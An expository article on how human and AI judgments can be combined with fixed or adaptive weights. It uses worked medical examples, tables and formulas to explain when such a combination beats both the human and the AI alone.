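# Fixed and adaptive rules for combining human and AI judgments, and when the combination beats both

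## Two judges, one decision: what it means to beat both

Combining human and AI judgments means having a person and a model assess the same cases and turning their two outputs into one prediction or decision. Doctors do this with programs that predict which patients will return to hospital, and judges with programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The approach is attractive because the person and the model use different information. A medical model can draw on millions of records, while a doctor who has looked after one patient for years knows things about that patient that aren't in any record. A good combination might therefore be more accurate than either alone. Often it isn't, because of the rule that combines the two outputs and the way the person's and the model's errors are distributed across cases.

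Suppose a doctor and a model each grade the severity of a disease in two patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Later tests establish the true severity.

| | True severity | Doctor's grade | Model's grade | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Patient B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. With squared error as the loss, the doctor has a loss of 0 on patient A and 4 on patient B, where the grade is off by 2. The model has losses of 4 and 0, so each has an average loss of 2. The grade halfway between theirs is off by 1 for both patients, so its average loss is 1, half that of either party. For yes-or-no questions, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

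Going halfway is one example of a *combination rule*, a function that takes the human's output and the AI's output and returns a single prediction or decision. Many such rules have the form

combined grade = w × doctor's grade + (1 − w) × model's grade

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the doctor's *weight*. Going halfway sets w to 0.5 for every patient, which makes it a *fixed weight*. An *adaptive weight* changes with the case, or with what the two parties report about it. Suppose the doctor has treated patient A for years and has never met patient B. A rule that sets w to 0.75 for familiar patients and 0.25 for strangers produces grades of 5.5 and 3.5, and the average loss drops to 0.25. Everything depends on familiarity being a good guide to who is right. Swap the two weights and the average loss is 2.25, worse than either party alone. (Some theoretical work attaches the weight to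 the parties' error rates instead of their predictions, and there a constant weight can never beat both.)

Some models output a probability, say a 30% chance that the disease is severe. Such a model is *calibrated* if a share p of the cases to which it gives probability p turn out positive. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of sorting cases into groups. The probability for a case has to equal the actual frequency of the outcome in that case's group. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee of accuracy, because the groups can be too coarse. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have severe disease. A model that outputs 20% for everybody is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but useless for telling patients apart. If 14 of the 40 older patients and 6 of the 60 younger ones have severe disease, a model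 that outputs 35% for the older patients and 10% for the younger is calibrated too. Its average squared error is 0.145, against 0.16 for the first model (counting severe disease as 1 and anything milder as 0). At the finest extreme, every distinct patient profile is its own group, and a predictor calibrated at that level is the best one possible with the data.

### Beating the human and beating both

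People who report that a human-AI combination works can mean two different things. *Augmentation* means that the combination has a lower average loss than the human alone. *Complementarity* means that it has a lower average loss than the human alone and than the AI alone. With L for average loss:

- augmentation: L(combination) < L(human)
- complementarity: L(combination) < the smaller of L(human) and L(AI)

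A tie with the better party does not count as beating both, and "human" here means the person working without the AI. The usual definition of complementarity comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which used the term "complementary performance". Terms still vary, and *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human-AI synergy" for the same thing.

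A system can easily achieve augmentation without complementarity. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives a medical example in which the unaided doctor has an average loss of 0.75 and the algorithm 0.5. Three versions of the doctor using the algorithm have average losses of 0.79, 0.53 and 0.45. The first is worse than either party alone, and the third is complementary because it beats both. The second causes confusion because a hospital that compared it only with its doctors would see loss fall by 0.22 and call the system a success, although letting the algorithm decide alone would have cut loss by 0.25.

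This is roughly what had happened in research on AI explanations by the time Bansal and colleagues wrote. Several studies had credited explanations with making people more accurate, and accuracy did rise. In one of them, on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, participants were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found in study after study that people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues later pooled 106 experiments and found the same result on average.

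Augmentation can still be the right goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The AI alone is then not an option, and a combination that outperforms the unaided human improves on the status quo. But if either party could do the job alone, a combination that performs worse than one of them is hard to justify on accuracy.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes several limits of complementarity as a yardstick. Nobody can compute it when the decision is made, because it requires the true outcomes. It is purely relative, so a team that is right on 42% of cases achieves it if its members alone are right on 40% and 38%. A gain of a tenth of a percentage point counts the same as a gain of ten points, however much extra time and effort it takes. An average over all patients can also hide a group for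 whom the combination does worse.

### Three ways of working

None of these definitions depends on how the two judgments meet. Nalisnick and colleagues sort the possibilities into three workflows.

The most common arrangement is AI assistance, in which the human looks at the AI's output and then decides. A radiologist who consults an image-analysis program before making a diagnosis works this way, combining the two judgments mentally without preset weights. More than 95% of the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection had a human make the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of the experimental evidence concerns this arrangement. It also makes the human's unaided performance harder to measure, because researchers have to record the person's answer before the AI's output appears or have other people do the task without the AI.

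In the second workflow, combination, the human and the AI judge separately and a formula merges their outputs. One project identified supernovae (exploding stars) by merging volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. Because both outputs are recorded, an analyst can test different weights on old cases and compare the losses.

Delegation, or *routing*, assigns each decision entirely to either the human or the AI. Online platforms use it to moderate content. A model catches the obviously prohibited posts, and the ambiguous ones go to a person who can apply cultural context and common sense. Routing is equivalent to an adaptive weight that can only be 0 or 1. It saves labour because the person handles only a fraction of the cases, but the system has to choose who decides before it has the human's answer.

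A routing system is a *selector* because it always returns either the human's output or the AI's. A doctor who, for each patient, either keeps the original grade or adopts the model's is also a selector, but one who moves partway towards the model's grade is not. This distinction affects what counts as beating both the human and the AI.

### The better party on average, or the better answer on each case

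In the two-patient example, the halfway grade had an average loss of 1, while the doctor and the model each had an average loss of 2, so the combination meets the definition of complementarity above. But the doctor's grade was exactly right for patient A, and the model's was exactly right for patient B. A *casewise oracle*, an imaginary selector that always picks the better of the two outputs, would therefore have had a loss of 0.

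A two-case example in Ferrario's (2026) *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* gives the same result. The team gains 2 − 1 = 1 against the party that is better on average, but falls short of the oracle, at 0 − 1 = −1. The first benchmark averages each party's losses over all cases and then takes the smaller average, while the oracle benchmark takes the smaller loss on each case and then averages. The oracle benchmark can never be larger than the first, and the two are equal only if one party is at least as good as the other on every case.

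The gap between the oracle's accuracy and the better judge's is the most that selection can gain. In the hotel-review study, the model was wrong on 13% of the reviews. The oracle would score 87%, the same as the model, if the participants were also wrong on all of those reviews, and 100% if they were right on all of them. Bansal and colleagues suspected that in studies where the AI is much more accurate than the human, the human tends to be wrong on nearly all the cases the AI gets wrong.

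Ferrario proves that no selector can be complementary under the oracle benchmark, whatever the task, the loss or the quality of the predictions. On any given case a selector returns one of the two available outputs, so its loss is at least as large as the smaller of the two losses. Because this holds for every case, it also holds for the average, so a selector can at best tie with the oracle. With the two patients, flawless routing would send A to the doctor and B to the model for a loss of 0, which is a gain of 2 over the party that is better on average but no gain over the oracle.

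Averaging two grades can beat the oracle. If the true severity is 6, the doctor's grade is 7 and the model's is 5, the average is exactly right, while the oracle's grade is off by 1. But averaging cannot beat the oracle when the inputs are probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the doctor puts the chance of severe disease at 60% and the model puts it at 80%. If the disease is severe, 80% was the better forecast, and every weighted average of the two is lower. If it is not severe, 60% was better, and every weighted average is higher. Ferrario shows that this holds for a broad family of losses, and that a rule can beat the oracle only if it can go outside the range between the two inputs, for instance to 90%.

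Ferrario favours the oracle benchmark where errors on individual cases matter a great deal, as in diagnosis, triage or court decisions, and accepts the average benchmark where the realistic alternative is one party handling everything. But even a hospital could replace its combined system only with the doctor or the model. The oracle is not a practical option, because picking the better answer every time requires already knowing the true severity. From here on, complementarity therefore means beating the better single party on average, unless the text names the oracle. The oracle remains useful as a ceiling on what routing could achieve.

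### From "which is better" to "both together"

For decades researchers mostly asked which of the two judges was better. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the question its standard form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert using informal judgment or a statistical rule predicts more accurately when both have the same information about a person and a short list of possible outcomes. As Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl found that the rules were seldom worse and often much better, and later reviews agreed. In a 2000 review of 136 predictions, Grove and colleagues found mechanical methods ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46%, nearly tied with the experts in 48%, and substantially behind them in fewer than 6%. Meehl allowed for an exception. A table of past behaviour might put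 the chance that a professor goes to the cinema on a Friday at 90%, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will put it near zero. Such "broken leg" cases suggest that the person and the rule could predict better together than alone, and *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* tested that idea in business forecasting in 1990. In all five of its forecasting situations, a combination of model and manager outperformed either alone. On average the combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 over the better single input. The study also assessed the simplest fixed weight, half model and half manager. Three decades later Bansal and colleagues made beating both parties an explicit standard for AI systems.

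Meehl's result and the 1990 one are compatible, and Recht's explanation of Meehl's result helps show why. Recht argues that the scoring method nearly determines which judge does better. Suppose 30% of the people with a certain record reoffend, and both judges have only that record. Under squared error, predicting 30% for everyone in the group gives the lowest average loss, whatever an expert may feel about one member. A statistical rule works out such rates, so an expert with the same data can at best match a rule that has them right. The argument doesn't cover the broken leg, because it is not in the data. Even in such cases, Meehl insisted on counting how often the expert's special insights turned out to be correct, because some people see exceptions far too often.

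So to improve on a well-fitted rule, a person needs something the rule lacks. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2023) complain that research on human-AI systems rarely specifies what that is. Their taxonomy lists the ways humans and AI systems can differ, including in their information, objectives and models of the world. A designer who expects a combination to beat both should be able to name at least one such difference and a combination rule that can use it.

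## Weights on error rates: why a constant weight fails and what a varying one must do

The simplest difference a combination can use is that the person does better on some kinds of case and the AI on others. A doctor might assess patients with unusual histories well and routine ones poorly, while an AI does the reverse. Donahue and colleagues' model of this situation uses only how common each kind of case is, how large each party's loss is on it, and how much influence the human has there. These quantities determine exactly when the combination beats both parties, whether the human's influence is constant or varies between kinds of case.

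### The model and its two assumptions

The model divides the cases into *case types*, which Donahue and colleagues call "regimes". Within a type the human has one loss rate, h, and the AI has one loss rate, a. Both can differ between types. If p is a type's share of all cases, the average losses of the two parties are

- H = sum of p × h over all types
- A = sum of p × a over all types

Neither party has to know which type a case belongs to, or even that the types exist. There can be any number of types, down to one for every single case, so dividing the cases up this way rules nothing out. The loss can be an error rate or a distance from the true value. (Ferrario describes the framework as one for yes-or-no classification, but it is wider than that, and its running example has doctors grading disease severity from 0 to 5.)

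The human and the AI have a combined loss of c on each type. Donahue and colleagues assume, first, that c depends only on the human's loss h and the AI's loss a on that type. If the human has a loss of 3% and the AI 5% on each of two types, the combined loss must be the same on both. A combined loss of 3% on one and 4% on the other would break the assumption.

The second assumption is that c lies between h and a, or equals one of them. If the human has a loss of 4% on some type and the AI 6%, their combined loss on that type must be between 4% and 6%. Donahue and colleagues defend this assumption as realistic, because complementarity would be trivial to achieve if the combined loss could take any value. The bound applies to each type separately, so the combined loss averaged over all types can still be lower than both H and A.

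Any number between h and a is a weighted average of the two, so the combined loss on a type always has the form

c = (1 − w) × a + w × h

where w, the human's weight, is between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows the three losses can solve for it: w = (c − a) / (h − a). If the doctor's loss on a type is 1, the model's is 0.35 and the doctor using the model has a loss of 0.51, then w is 0.16 / 0.65, or about 0.25.

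This weight multiplies the doctor's loss rate, whereas the weight in the two-patient example multiplied the doctor's grade. One way to picture it is as selection. The system uses the doctor's answer on a quarter of the cases of that type and the model's answer on the rest, without regard to which of them happens to be right. The expected loss is then exactly 0.25h + 0.75a. (If the system could tell which answer was better on some of those cases, an analyst would have to split the type in two.)

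### Why a constant weight fails

Suppose w is the same for every type. It then comes outside the sum, and the average loss of the combination is

C = (1 − w) × A + w × H

A weighted average of two numbers cannot be below the smaller of them, so C is at least as large as the smaller of A and H, and complementarity is impossible.

With H = 0.75 and A = 0.50, a constant human weight of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.575 and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.625, regardless of how the losses vary across types. In the selection picture, a constant weight of 0.3 corresponds to a hospital that sends a random 30% of its patients to the doctor and the rest to the model. Because this assignment ignores whether the doctor or the model is better for each patient, the hospital would do better to leave every patient to the model. Donahue and colleagues interpret a constant weight as describing a decision-maker who doesn't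 know the two loss rates or ignores them.

Letting the weight vary doesn't help if the human's loss is H on every type and the AI's is A on every type. The combined loss then lies between H and A on every type, and so does its average. Constant losses are unlikely in practice, as Donahue and colleagues say, though computational work often assumes them.

Dominance is a more realistic obstacle. If the AI is at least as good as the human on every type, the combined loss is at least a on every type, so its average cannot drop below A. The same holds with the roles reversed. When an AI has overtaken its users on every type, giving it to them can still achieve augmentation, but the AI alone would do at least as well as the pair.

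If each party is strictly better on at least one type, however, a rule that follows the human wherever h is below a, and the AI everywhere else, achieves complementarity. Donahue and colleagues show that this rule is the best one under their assumptions, but doubt that it describes real decision-makers. It is less demanding than the casewise oracle because it picks the party with the lower loss rate for the whole type, and that party can still be wrong on a particular case. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, summarise the result as showing that complementarity is achievable exactly when each party has an advantage on some subset of the cases. They warn that one generally cannot identify those subsets from the two parties' predictions alone.

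The remaining impossibility result is that a *convex* rule can never be complementary. One way to calculate a combined loss across several case types is to apply the rule to each type and average the results, which gives C. Another is to average the AI's losses and the human's losses separately, which gives A and H, and then apply the rule to those two averages. A rule is convex if the first calculation never gives a smaller number than the second. By the second assumption, applying the rule to A and H gives at least the smaller of the two, so a convex rule's C can't be below both. A constant weight is convex because the two calculations give the same number. A rule that always ends up with the worse party's loss is also convex.

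The ideal rule is not convex, and its advantage comes from picking the better party on each type. Suppose two types are equally common, and the human's losses on them are 1.15 and 0.35, while the AI's are 0.2 and 0.8. Picking the AI on the first type and the human on the second gives an average loss of 0.275. Picking one party for both types gives an average loss of 0.75 with the human or 0.50 with the AI.

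Convexity is a property of a rule that maps each pair of loss rates to one combined loss, so this result needs the first assumption. The other proofs hold without that assumption, even if two types with identical loss rates get different weights. Donahue and colleagues leave relaxing both assumptions to future work, but their conclusions depend mainly on the second.

### What a varying weight must do

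Suppose the AI is at least as good on average, so that complementarity means C < A. On a type where the human has weight w, the combination's loss differs from the AI's by

c − a = w × (h − a)

The combination therefore beats the AI exactly when

sum of p × w × (h − a) < 0

A type's term is negative if the human is better on that type and positive if the human is worse, and the weight sets how much the term counts. The human's influence has to reduce error on the first group of types by more than it increases error on the second.

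Donahue and colleagues rearrange this to separate the average gap between the parties from the variation around it. Let d be the amount by which the AI's loss on a type exceeds the AI's own average, minus the same amount for the human:

d = (a − A) − (h − H)

This is the AI's relative excess loss. It is positive on types where the AI does unusually badly compared with the human. Since h − a equals (H − A) − d, the condition becomes

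(H − A) × mean of w < mean of (w × d)

where both means weight each type by its share p. Because d averages to zero, the right-hand side is the covariance between w and d, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together:

(H − A) × mean of w < Cov(w, d)

The condition is necessary and sufficient. Its right side minus its left side equals A − C, the amount by which the combination beats the AI.

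The human needs more weight on the types where the AI is at its worst relative to the human. The covariance measures how well the weight does this, and it must exceed the left side, which is the AI's average lead multiplied by the human's average weight. A constant weight has zero covariance, so it can never meet this condition. If the two are equally good on average, the left side is zero and any positive covariance is enough. If the human is better on average, the same covariance must exceed (A − H) times the AI's average weight.

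Halving the human's weight on every type halves both sides of the condition, so a combination that was worse than the AI stays worse, but by half as much. If doctors are told to rely on the model more, and they reduce their own weight by the same proportion for every type of patient, they can reduce the damage but can't produce complementarity. To produce it, they have to change which patients they rely on the model for.

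For yes-or-no decisions the condition comes down to counting. Make every case its own type, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then h − a is zero whenever the two parties agree, and the human's weight matters only when they disagree. The combination beats the AI if overriding the AI in favour of the human's answer is right more often than it is wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this is necessary and sufficient for complementarity when the AI is the more accurate party and the final decision never departs from an answer that both share. In one of the clinical studies they reanalyse, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. They kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times, and were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their final accuracy was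 77%, against 80% for the AI alone. (They abandoned a shared answer only 12 times, so the overrides account for most of the shortfall.)

### The same averages, four different outcomes

In the earlier medical example, a doctor with an average loss of 0.75 uses an algorithm with an average loss of 0.50. Much depends on the details behind those averages. Donahue and colleagues suppose that patients come in two equally common types. The table gives their scenarios, with the covariance and the cost calculated from the losses and weights.

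| | Human loss (type 1, type 2) | AI loss (type 1, type 2) | Human weight (type 1, type 2) | Covariance | Cost | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the wrong party | 1, 0.5 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.16 | 0.125 | 0.785 |
| Sensible weights, modest differences | 1, 0.5 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.525 |
| Sensible weights, large differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.45 |
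| Type 1 harder for both | 1.48, 0.02 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.45 |

In the scenario with modest differences, the doctor is worse than the algorithm on type 1 and better on type 2, and the better judge gets more weight on each. On type 1 the algorithm's loss is 0.15 below its own average and the doctor's is 0.25 above, so d is −0.4. On type 2 it is +0.4. The covariance is half of (0.25 × −0.4) plus half of (0.75 × 0.4), which is 0.10. To beat the algorithm, the combination needs a covariance greater than the gap of 0.25 times the average weight of 0.5, which is 0.125. It falls short by 0.025, so its loss is 0.525, compared with the algorithm's 0.50.

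So a doctor can give more weight to whichever of the two is more accurate on every type of patient and still do worse than the algorithm alone. Each unit of weight on the doctor raises the error rate by 0.65 on type 1 but lowers it by only 0.15 on type 2. To beat the algorithm, the doctor's weight on type 1 must be less than 3/13 of the weight on type 2. Here the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, a ratio of 1/3, which is too high.

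A rule that Donahue and colleagues adapt from earlier work also shows how demanding this is. Under this rule, the decision-maker picks the better party for the type with some fixed probability. The weights of 0.25 and 0.75 correspond to picking correctly 75% of the time. With these losses, the decision-maker would have to pick correctly more than 81% of the time to beat the algorithm.

Larger differences between the parties make the task easier. In the third scenario, the average losses and weights are unchanged, but the doctor's losses are now 1.15 and 0.35 and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8. The values of d grow to −0.7 and +0.7, the covariance rises to 0.175, and the combination beats the algorithm by 0.05. Picking the better party a little more than 68% of the time would now be enough to beat the algorithm. However, the combined loss on type 2 is about 0.46, higher than the doctor's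 0.35, and no complementary system in this model can have a lower loss than the unaided human on every type.

A better algorithm can also undo complementarity. If the algorithm's loss in the third scenario falls by 0.1 on both types, to 0.1 and 0.7, the covariance stays at 0.175 because the improvement is the same on both. But the gap between the doctor and the algorithm grows to 0.35, which raises the loss added by the average weight on the doctor to 0.175. The combined loss falls from 0.45 to 0.40, the same as the new algorithm's loss alone. Patients are better off on average than before, but the doctor no longer improves average accuracy.

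The scenario with weights on the wrong party uses the modest differences again but gives the doctor a weight of 0.9 on type 1 and 0.1 on type 2. The covariance becomes negative, and the combined loss of 0.785 is worse than the doctor's alone. Swapping the weights of 0.25 and 0.75 instead would give a loss of 0.725, slightly better than the doctor's and much worse than the algorithm's.

This scenario also exposes a slip in the paper. For two types, Donahue and colleagues restate the condition as a minimum size for d, which for equally common types is

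(H − A) × (w₁ + w₂) / |w₂ − w₁|

where w₁ and w₂ are the human's weights on the two types. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75 the minimum is 0.5, which correctly separates the second scenario (0.4) from the third (0.7). But the absolute values discard the direction of the weights. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a minimum of about 0.31, and the scenario passes with 0.4 even though it has the worst result of all. The formula is correct only if the larger weight is on the type where d is positive, a requirement that appears in the paper's proof but not in the statement of the result.

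In the last scenario, both parties find type 1 harder. This could happen if type 1 consisted of low-resolution images, which are difficult for everyone. The combination still has a loss of 0.45, and the reason is visible in the numbers. Compared with the third scenario, both the doctor and the algorithm have 0.33 more loss on type 1 and 0.33 less on type 2. The condition depends only on the difference h − a on each type, and adding the same amount to both leaves that difference alone. So complementarity doesn't require the human to be good where the AI is bad. It is enough that the human's lead or deficit changes enough from type to type. (Two captions in the paper give the doctor's deviations from average to the algorithm and the other way round, but the losses themselves are correct.)

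Donahue and colleagues point out that making an algorithm's losses more uneven may require retraining it, and may not always be possible. To make human losses more uneven, they suggest concentrating effort on one part of the workload, for instance by having several people look at those cases.

### A weight on losses is not a weight on predictions

In this work, the combined loss is linear in the two loss rates once w is known, but w can differ for every type. The result on constant weights is a short corollary, and the covariance condition deals with weights that vary. Even so, some later papers treat the work as a study of fixed weights only. Campagner and colleagues, for example, write that it stays within linear rules, "which assume fixed weights for each agent".

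*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) more fairly criticizes the model for taking the weights as given instead of deriving them from how a person processes the AI's information. A hospital that knew its loss rates could use the model to find out which weights would work, but not to predict which weights its doctors would end up with.

The two-patient example, where the grade halfway between the doctor's and the model's beat both, is also consistent with the impossibility of gaining from a constant weight on the losses, because the fixed weight of 0.5 on the grades was an adaptive weight on the losses. For patient A, the doctor's loss was 0, the model's was 4 and the combined grade's was 1, which implies a weight of 0.75 on the doctor's loss. For patient B, the doctor's and model's losses were swapped, so the weight on the doctor's loss was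 0.25. The weight favoured the more accurate party both times, without anyone knowing which party that was, because halving an error cuts its square to a quarter.

Rastogi and colleagues put their weights on the outputs, while Donahue and colleagues put theirs on the loss rates. The difference shows in how Rastogi and colleagues measure complementarity. They separate an "across-instance" form, in which the weights differ between cases, from a "within-instance" form, in which both parties contribute to the same case. In one of their examples, the human weight is 0.3 on all four cases, so all of the complementarity is within-instance. A constant weight of 0.3 on the loss rates could never produce complementarity.

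Averaging predictions can break the second assumption, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the true severity is 6 and the two grades are 7 and 5, each grade has a loss of 1 but their average has a loss of 0. A weighted average of the two losses would still be 1 for any weight between 0 and 1. The theorem on constant weights, which is about choosing between error rates, therefore does not cover averages of numerical predictions.

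## Averaging numerical predictions: how a fixed weight can beat both

Suppose a doctor and a model each predict how many days patients will stay in hospital. The doctor's mean squared error is 9 and the model's is 4. The square roots of these numbers, the *root-mean-square errors*, give the typical size of an error in days, which is 3 for the doctor and 2 for the model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the hospital can reduce the mean squared error to 3.49, lower than either achieves alone, by averaging the predictions with a weight of 0.23 on the doctor's and 0.77 on the model's. These weights are the same for every patient, so the hospital doesn't need to know which patients the doctor predicts better.

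### The best fixed weight

Let h and a now stand for the two predictions for a patient, instead of loss rates. The combined prediction is w × h + (1 − w) × a. Because the weights add up to 1, its error is the same weighted average of the two parties' errors. Squaring that error and averaging over patients gives

mean squared error = w² × H + (1 − w)² × A + 2w(1 − w) × r × √H × √A

H and A are the average losses of the human and the AI as before, here their mean squared errors, and r is the error correlation. To calculate r, multiply the doctor's error by the model's error for each patient, average the products, and divide by the product of the two root-mean-square errors. (If neither party predicts too high or too low on average, r is the ordinary correlation coefficient. If a doctor's predictions run two days too long on average, the hospital can subtract the two days before averaging.)

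With r = 0.3, the average product of the errors is 0.3 × 3 × 2 = 1.8. Equal weights then give 2.25 + 1 + 0.9 = 4.15, which is better than the doctor but worse than the model. As w varies, the mean squared error follows a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is at

best w = (A − r√H√A) / (H + A − 2r√H√A)

In the example, the best weight is 2.2 / 9.4, or about 0.234, which gives an error of 3.485. The hospital doesn't need to use exactly this weight. Any weight above zero and below twice the best one, here 0.468, beats the model alone, but equal weighting, at 0.5, is slightly too high.

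The best weight is positive only if the numerator is, which means

r < √A / √H

when the AI is the better party. In general, the error correlation has to be below the ratio of the smaller root-mean-square error to the larger. In the example the limit is 2/3. At exactly that correlation, the doctor's prediction amounts to the model's prediction with unrelated noise added, so averaging it in can only do harm. If the two parties are equally accurate, the limit is 1, and almost any difference between them is useful. If the errors are uncorrelated, some positive weight on the human helps however inaccurate the human is, though the weight and the gain may be tiny.

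The table shows how much depends on the correlation when the two mean squared errors stay at 9 and 4.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the doctor (0 to 1) | Error at the best weight | Error at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.35 | 1.97 | 2.35 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 3.49 | 4.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 3.97 | 5.05 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.65 |

Equal weights beat the model only if the correlation is below 0.25. If the doctor's mean squared error were more than three times the model's, equal weights would lose to the model even with uncorrelated errors. At a correlation of 0.8, a hospital could still use the doctor's prediction to reduce error if it were willing to use a negative weight. Setting w to about −0.24 would move the model's prediction away from the doctor's and give an error of 3.81. Some forecasting systems allow negative weights, although using one hardly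 gives the doctor a say in the prediction.

### Why the constant-weight theorem does not rule this out

Donahue and colleagues' theorem, that a constant weight on loss rates can never beat both parties, is still true. An identity connects it to averaging. For every patient,

squared error of the average = w × (human's squared error) + (1 − w) × (AI's squared error) − w(1 − w) × (h − a)²

For patient A in the two-patient example, the doctor's loss was 0, the model's was 4 and their grades differed by 2. Half of each loss adds up to 2, and subtracting a quarter of the squared difference leaves 1, which is the loss of the halfway grade. Averaged over all patients, the identity becomes

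mean squared error = w × H + (1 − w) × A − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the mean squared disagreement between the two predictions. In the hospital example D is 9.4, and at the best weight the numbers are 5.170 − 1.685 = 3.485.

The first two terms are the constant-weight combination of loss rates, and by the theorem their sum is at least 4. Sending a random 23.4% of patients to the doctor and the rest to the model would give a mean squared error of 5.17. Averaging the two predictions with the same weight lowers that by 1.685, because squared error weights large misses so heavily that two moderate errors add up to less than one large error and one small one.

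The gain from averaging depends on the loss function. With absolute error, where a miss of four days counts twice as much as a miss of two, averaging improves on the mean of the two parties' errors only for patients where one prediction is too high and the other too low. Two probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome can never fall on opposite sides of it, since the outcome counts as 0 or 1. Under squared error, averaging them can still beat the better party overall, though not the casewise oracle. Yes-or-no answers given without probabilities have no midpoint, so they need a different analysis.

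Rearranging the identity gives a simpler condition. When the AI is the better party, an average with a positive weight on the human beats it exactly when

H − A < (1 − w) × D

The gap in accuracy has to be smaller than the disagreement, with some room to spare. The best weight can also be written as

best w = ½ − (H − A) / (2D)

so two equally accurate parties should always get equal weights, whatever their error correlation. With more parties, equal accuracy is no longer enough. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this reasoning to a broad family of scoring rules for predicted distributions, and finds that when all forecasters perform equally well, the best constant weights are those that maximise expected disagreement.

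Disagreement does not by itself make the combination better. If the doctor became more erratic, D would rise, but H would rise by just as much and the best weight on the doctor would fall. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) show this in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* with a formula for the largest possible gain. The formula multiplies the better party's error on each case by the difference between the two predictions, averages these products, squares the average and divides by the mean squared disagreement. In the hospital example this is 2.2² / 9.4, or 0.515, the difference between 4 and 3.485. If the doctor's departures from the model are unrelated to the model's errors, the average product is zero and so is the gain.

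### The same optimum as a picture

Ferrario reaches the same weight through geometry, treating the doctor's predictions for n patients as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and doing the same with the model's predictions and the true lengths of stay. A party's mean squared error is then the squared distance from its point to the true point, divided by n. Raising w from 0 to 1 moves the combined prediction along a straight line from the model's point to the doctor's, and the best weight puts it at the point on that line closest to the truth.

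Moving the model's prediction towards the doctor's helps only if the move partly reverses the model's error. This requires the angle θ between the model's error and the step from the model to the doctor to be greater than 90 degrees. In the hospital example it is about 111 degrees. The lowest mean squared error is A × sin²θ, or 4 × 0.871, which is again 3.485. A fixed weight can remove only the part of the model's error that lies along the line between the two predictions, which accounts for 13% of the model's mean squared error here and leaves the other 87%.

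The doctor's point also has to be far enough from the model's. Ferrario illustrated this with a real model of Californian house prices and synthetic human predictions placed at chosen angles and distances from the model's. When the human's departures pointed the same way as the model's errors, or at right angles to them, the best weight on the human was 0. At 135 degrees but only a short distance away, the human was a slightly improved copy of the model, so the best weight was 1, which means using the human's prediction alone. Averages beat both parties only when the departures went against the model's errors and were large enough to overshoot. Ferrario measures success against the casewise oracle, which changes the size of the reported gain but not the best weight.

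### Estimating the weight, and the case for not bothering

Economists were combining forecasts long before anyone averaged human and AI predictions. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using weights based on each set's past errors, and found that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either. The economist Graham Elliott compares the method to choosing an investment portfolio, where the variances and covariances of the assets determine how much of each to hold. By the time of Clemen's (1989) review, *Combining forecasts*, the literature had grown to more than 200 items.

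A hospital that wants to use the formula needs to estimate H, A and either r or D. It can get all of these from joint data, meaning both predictions and the true outcome for the same patients. Without joint data, it can take H and A from separate accuracy records if they cover similar patients, and it can measure D by comparing the predictions before any outcomes are known. Separate records give a noisier estimate of the gap between H and A, though, because one set may happen to contain easier patients than the other. Any estimate from past cases also assumes that the human and the AI will keep performing as they did, which is a large assumption if the AI has just been updated.

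A weight that differs from the best one by δ adds D × δ² to the mean squared error. In the hospital example, equal weights are off by 0.266, which adds 0.665 and raises the error from 3.485 to 4.15. An estimated weight is also off, by an amount that varies with the sample of patients. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, and the hospital fits the weight by least squares to records of n patients, this adds an average of 3.485 / (n − 2). The estimated weight then does better on average than equal weights with at least eight patients, and better than the model alone with at least nine.

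That is very little data, but the hospital would need much more if the doctor were better, with a mean squared error of 5 instead of 9. The best weight would then be 0.42 and the lowest error 2.88, while equal weights would give 2.92. The hospital would need records of about 75 patients before it could expect the estimated weight to beat equal weights, and even knowing the best weight exactly would reduce the error by only 0.04.

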